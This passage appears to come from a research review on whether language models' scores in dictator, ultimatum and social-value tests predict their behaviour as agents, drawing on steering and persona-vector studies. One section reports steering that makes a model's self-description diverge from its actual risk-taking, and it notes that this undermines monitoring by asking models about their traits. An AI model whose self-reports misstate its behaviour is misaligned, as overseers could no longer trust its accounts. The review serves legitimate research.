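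Real choices are messier, so the method also estimates how reliably the model picks the better option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last move and how often it chooses at random. For each combination of preferences and mistakes, the method calculates how probable the observed choices would be, and it gives more weight to combinations that make those choices more probable. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't perfectly separate preferences from mistakes, since different combinations can sometimes explain the same choices.

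They used this method on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games lasting one to five rounds. In the second game, both players risked a loss if they contributed too little, and in the third they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. As an outside check, the researchers estimated the same weights from fifteen kinds of one-off choice task, including SVO allocations and the Equality Equivalence Test, which measures attitudes to inequality.

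By default, the models gave both players' money about equal weight in the choice tasks but not in the games, and they gave inequality almost no weight in either. The researchers then used the estimates from the choice tasks to predict the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because planning ahead no longer matters in the last round.

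Estimates carried over better from one game to another. The researchers gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, fitted the method to one game and used it to predict choices in the next. In most comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than those that assumed the model followed its persona perfectly. However, this result applies to models with assigned priorities, and even their estimates varied between games. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game with the threatened loss but 0.42 in the one with the shared stock.

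The games were still much simpler than agentic work. The partner followed a fixed rule that the prompt disclosed, and the researchers tested only one wording of each game. A model that learned to maximise its own score in anything that looks like a game might still be considerate when sharing a calendar with other people.

### From games to delegated work

No published study appears to have tested whether a default model's dictator, ultimatum or SVO scores predict what that model does in a shared-resource simulation, a realistic negotiation or delegated work. Researchers often assume that the scores do predict this. Affonso, for example, argues that the cooperative tendencies measured in games will shape how agents negotiate contracts and buy supplies, but tested the models only in games.

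Shared-resource simulations usually assign players a social value orientation (SVO) instead of measuring it. In Slumbers and colleagues' simulated Mars settlement, players assigned an SVO angle of −15 degrees put three blocks of time per round into the shared infrastructure, and those assigned 60 degrees put in seven.

Good intentions may not lead to good results in such simulations either. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of smaller models in a rich environment often survived longer when researchers set them up as selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which most collapses came from failing to think through the long-term effects of harvesting, so a researcher who treated every collapse as selfishness would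 mostly be measuring planning ability.

Negotiation studies have found differences between models but have not linked those differences to test scores. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran two models through an auction in which the best strategy is to bid one's true value. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close to that value. The surrounding software also affected results, since a structured protocol for bargaining raised the share of successful negotiations from about 97% and 93% to 100% for both models.

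In other studies, the model's choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks, including agentic ones, and then had to do the tasks they chose. Such choices are closer to what economists mean by preferences than hypothetical gifts are, but they show which work a model picks, not how it treats others while doing it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines whether models perform better when success brings an outcome they rank highly, and describes a gap between how models rank outcomes and how they behave.

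### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test would first give each model the dictator game, both roles in the ultimatum game and the social value orientation (SVO) test, using at least ten wordings, shuffled options and several exchange rates between the players' payoffs. The same models would then do three jobs as agents in separate conversations: sharing a computing budget with other teams, negotiating a supply contract and assigning unpopular shifts. Researchers would use the logs to score what the agents took, offered or assigned, so that a judge model's bias couldn't affect the result.

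In a dictator game the money supposedly belongs to the model, but when the model works as an agent, the money belongs to a client. An agent that refuses to give away a client's money may be loyal rather than selfish. Researchers should therefore have the models play the games twice, once for themselves and once for a client, and say in advance which version they expect to predict behaviour in each job.

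The number of models matters more than the number of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r, a study needs about

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

independent models. That is 85 models for a correlation of 0.30. If the models come in families of four, and half of the variation in both the scores and the behaviour lies between families, 85 becomes about 150. Zierahn and colleagues managed to give questionnaires to 244 models, but many small models would struggle with the jobs.

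Each model would also need many runs. If differences between models account for 10% of the variation between runs, as they did for the weakest features that passed the trajectory study's filters, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.26 with 30 runs per model and about 0.29 with 100.

To control for the system prompt, every model would take the tests and do the jobs under the same five prompts: an empty one, a one-line one, a long commercial one, one that stresses profit and one that stresses fairness. The main analysis would use scores from one prompt to predict behaviour under another, because a sentence about fairness in a shared prompt could raise both the gift and the contract offer, producing a correlation caused by the prompt. Each model would also do the jobs in at least two harnesses, to control for the software.

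Each job would also need a version without conflicting interests, to test whether the agent can do the work, and a version with explicit orders to be selfish or generous. If those orders didn't change the results, the job couldn't measure differences in generosity, so a correlation of zero wouldn't show that the scores fail to predict behaviour.

The last comparison would be with a simpler method, predicting behaviour in one job from behaviour in the other two. If that worked better than the games, a company choosing an agent could skip the dictator game and give each candidate a short trial job.

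## What a score could be a property of

A company that only needs an agent to assign shifts fairly can run a trial job without deciding what a test score describes. That question is harder to avoid when someone says a model *is* generous, because the claim also covers prompts, tasks and future versions that nobody has tested.

### Four readings of a score

A score could describe the trained network itself, regardless of what it is writing. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this reading because it proposes estimating a model's Big Five traits from its internal activity.

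A score could instead describe a character. A base model can continue text by all sorts of real and fictional people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it. Agreeableness would then be a trait of the Assistant, much as it can be a trait of a character in a novel. They credit earlier writers with the idea and are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains, since the network might also have goals that the character doesn't. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to something narrower, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

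Third, the score may mostly describe the prompt. Lin warns that personality testing can become "prompt archaeology", in which repeated questions only uncover the features of a prompt that trigger consistent answers. Finally, Ye and colleagues treat a score as a regular pattern of output and make no claim about what underlies it.

The readings lead to different expectations, although their supporters don't set them out in this form:

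| What the score describes | New wording | Persona prompt | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Little change | Characters differ, but share some tendencies | Depends on how much the network changed |
| The assistant character | Little change while the assistant is answering | The new character's score replaces the assistant's | Little change if the developer trains the same character |
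| The prompt | Often a large change | Often a large change | Little change if the prompt stays the same |
| A pattern of output | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

The published results don't fit any row perfectly. Shao and colleagues' program could tell nine models apart when all nine had answered the same questions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Persona prompts can change scores a lot, as the character reading predicts. But GPT-4 gave all 310 of Mercer and colleagues' characters the same rating for "murderous", which suggests some tendencies persist across characters.

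The models' internal activity also gives the character reading some support. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded the models' average internal activity in each. This activity varied most along a dimension that ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble a professional assistant. The default models were almost at the assistant end of this dimension and closer to the middle of the other dimensions.

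Training ties the models only loosely to the assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept them close to it, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. Personality questionnaires ask about feelings and the self, so a long questionnaire given in a single conversation might change the character it is supposed to measure.

### Causes and predictions

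Lin's two conditions for validity come from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The concept of validity* (2004). The attribute must exist, and changes in it must cause changes in the scores. Correlation alone isn't enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But shoe size isn't a valid measure of reading ability, since teaching children to read doesn't make their feet grow.

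Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests to employers, takes the opposite view. It argues that no structures in the brain correspond to the traits psychologists have proposed, so nobody can establish whether a test measures a trait accurately. It therefore defines validity as the ability to predict outcomes, so a measure of sales performance is valid if it predicts sales performance.

This pragmatic view is attractive for language models because it avoids arguments about whether a network can have a personality. It doesn't justify the existing tests, though, since most of them predict behaviour poorly. A prediction can also fail without warning if its cause is unknown. Shoe size predicts how well children read because both increase with age, but it barely predicts how well adults read. Similarly, a questionnaire that works for this year's chatbots could stop working when developers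 change their training methods.

Lin's framework combines the causal view with ordinary psychometric checks and requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Using a model to sort text requires the least evidence, followed by describing the model's own behaviour, simulating people and explaining human thought. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin's practical companion to the framework, lists the evidence needed at each level. To describe a model's traits, researchers need reliable scores, items that group as expected, sensible correlations with other measures and some evidence about how the answers arise. Only claims about human thought require experiments on the model's internal workings.

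This fits awkwardly with the causal view. Whether agreeableness causes an agreeableness score is still a question when nobody is trying to explain human thought. Researchers need an experiment that changes the attribute if they mean that the model has a trait, but not if they use "agreeable" as the name of a pattern.

Ye and colleagues doubt that a trait means the same thing in people and in models. They compare giving human tests to models with using a questionnaire from one culture in another without checking that the concept exists there. Because the human traits often fail to appear in models' answers, they conclude that traits need new definitions for models. Lin similarly recommends "computational analogs", which keep a trait's role in explaining behaviour without assuming a human mechanism. For example, a definition of conscientiousness for agents might include checking work and finishing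 tasks, but not feeling guilty about being untidy.

### Changing generosity from the inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In open models, researchers can read and change these numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because many concepts are mixed together in the same list. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. *Steering* means adding a chosen pattern, or direction, to the activations while the model runs, as Cook and colleagues did with their control vectors.

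Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model two dictator game prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% as the generous character, 22.1% as the selfish one, and 46.4% when given no character.

The researchers then looked for features that differed between the two prompts, and kept those that differed in the same direction in eight other pairs with new wording or amounts. They selected the 2,048 strongest out of roughly 8.5 million. Some promoted words like "split" and "equal", and others promoted words like "zero" and "minimal".

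The researchers tested whether these features affected giving by copying the features' values from one prompt's run into the other's. Most of the effect came from a group of features that were also relatively active on maths and other multi-step problems. Copying this group's values from the selfish character's run into the generous character's lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the gap between the two characters. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 lowered it by only 0.6 points.

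They also combined features into a steering vector and used it without assigning the model a character. Adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. It also worked in other games. In the trust game, where a player sends money to a partner who may return some of it, the model sent 16.4% of its money without the vector, 43.2% with it added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

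This is good evidence that the features help cause the model's choices, but "altruism" may be the wrong name for them. In the ultimatum game, the added vector also made the model demand more as a responder. Concern for the other player's payoff would give it no reason to do that, but a preference for equal shares would, so the vector might represent a rule of fair division.

Steering might also partly push the model towards larger numbers, because in all of these games the larger number was the generous or fair answer. Steering barely changed the model's answers to three reasoning problems, which counts against this, but those problems have definite answers that a mild push might not shift. One of the prompt pairs asked about receiving money instead of allocating it, which may have removed some features of this kind. A better check would be to steer the model while asking how much it would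 keep.

### Persona vectors

Researchers, including some at Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The model produces some responses that show the trait and some that don't, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups. Adding the vector to the model's activations should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), such vectors can track and control changes in traits caused by prompts or further training.

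Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from its responses to 50 moral dilemmas. Adding the vector raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from 15 to 55 dollars out of 100. Subtracting it had weaker effects, and subtracting a large multiple of it made the model give more again. Strong steering in either direction may therefore raise gifts partly by disrupting the model.

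In several games, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's language more forgiving, as rated by GPT-4.1 mini, but made its choices less forgiving. In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence after a betrayal, then sent about 30 dollars, less than it had sent without steering.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for the same kind of split between words and actions. They steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, while the models answered two questionnaires and did two gambling tasks. One task involved turning over cards, and the other involved pumping up a balloon that could burst. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of steering in random directions.

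| Source of the direction | Changed self-report | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker's personality | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions for a particular task | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in a task | Weak, inconsistent effects | 16 of 16 |

The personality directions, one of which followed the persona-vector method, made models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. Directions from task instructions seemed to do both. But when the researchers removed components related to wording and quantity, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, so much of the effect had come from pushing models towards larger amounts. This makes the similar worry about the altruism vector more serious.

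Kocielnik and colleagues could also make self-report and behaviour move in opposite ways by combining a direction that changed one with a direction that changed the other. A model's self-report could describe it as cautious while it gambled more, or the reverse. This worked in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. The models were small and made single decisions, so results might differ for larger agents, but the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model's behaviour by asking about its traits.

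Sun and Zhang may have had more success with the dictator game because their moral dilemmas already involved things like giving to charity and helping colleagues, whereas the personality descriptions in the risk study never mentioned the gambling tasks.

### Why steering doesn't explain differences between models

Alcohol slows people's reactions, and an experimenter can show this by having them drink. But if everyone in a driving test is sober, alcohol explains none of the differences in their reaction times. Similarly, a steering experiment can show that a feature affects how much a model gives without showing that models differ in that feature when they aren't steered.

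Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor such as extraversion can describe how people differ from each other without describing a process inside any one person. Claims about differences and claims about processes need separate evidence, so a factor analysis of many models can't establish what happens inside one of them, and a steering experiment on one model can't establish how models differ.

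Suppose that a default model's gift is

gift = c + λa + e

where a is the strength of its generosity feature, λ is the feature's effect, c is a constant and e is everything else. Steering changes a and so reveals λ. The share of the differences between models that comes from the feature is

λ²σ_a² / (λ²σ_a² + σ_e²)

if a and e are unrelated, with σ_a and σ_e as their standard deviations across models. If one extra unit of the feature raises the gift by 10 percentage points, steering will look impressive. But if default models differ by only 0.1 units, and everything else varies by 5 points, the feature explains about 4% of the differences in gifts.

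To find out whether default models differ, researchers would have to measure the feature in many of them, but each model has its own activations, with no common unit. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* proposes placing each model's neutral state on a line between its states under prompts for the two ends of the trait. Applied to gifts instead of activations, this method puts Llama 3.1 8B at (46.4 − 22.1) / (49.1 − 22.1), or 90% of the way from selfish to generous. But another model might interpret "selfish" differently, so its 90% might not mean the same thing.

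A vector built from prompts may also miss what the model does by default. Ye and colleagues describe evidence that models express values learned in training and values requested in a prompt through partly different internal components. Models can also contain traits they don't normally show. Zeng (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted 53 traits in two open models into those they showed by default, those that steering could bring out, and those that resisted the standard steering method. Even "evil", which resisted that method, appeared when Zeng used a vector from a further-trained version of the model. Steering a model into acting evil doesn't mean it is evil by default, and the same is true of generosity.

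### Bad tests or no dispositions?

When a personality test fails on a model, the test may be bad, or the model may have no stable disposition to measure. Lin emphasises the first possibility and gives examples of other methods that work better. In one, researchers replaced self-report with an association task using 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. The result is strong, but making positive associations is much more similar to writing positive text than being agreeable is to helping somebody.

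Blaming the test is unconvincing on its own, because anyone can do it after any failure. One common excuse is that questionnaires written for humans don't suit models. Contreras removed it by writing a questionnaire about models' own habits, and the scores still predicted people's ratings poorly. After enough failed tests, the failures become evidence that the trait isn't there.

However, the claim that models have no stable dispositions goes too far. Song, Yang and colleagues could recognise a model from its working habits 90% of the time on new tasks. A stable disposition can also produce different behaviour in different situations. A person can write formally at work and casually to friends without having two personalities. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by what persists across situations, so that the persona and the situation together predict behaviour. This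 definition is sensible as long as researchers say in advance which situations should matter. Otherwise they could explain the jump in Gemini's giving between "Bitcoin" and "BTC" by calling the abbreviation a new situation.

The evidence so far fits a middle position, that models have many stable but narrow habits and few broad, humanlike traits. In the risk study, directions taken from a model's choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of their effect in the other. If those models had a general appetite for risk, more of the effect should have carried over. People's risk-taking also varies between areas of life, but part of it is general.

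Training might create broader dispositions. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work in which models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking, so self-reports can sometimes follow a real change in behaviour. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe a way to change an assistant's character through training, which they found more effective than system prompts or steering.

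Such methods could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train copies of one model to differ in how much they give away, confirm the differences in realistic tasks, and then give every copy the dictator game and a questionnaire. If the copies' scores are in the wrong order, the tests are failing to measure a disposition that is known to be there. If the order is right but the same tests show no consistent differences between default models, the more likely explanation is that those models hardly differ in generosity.
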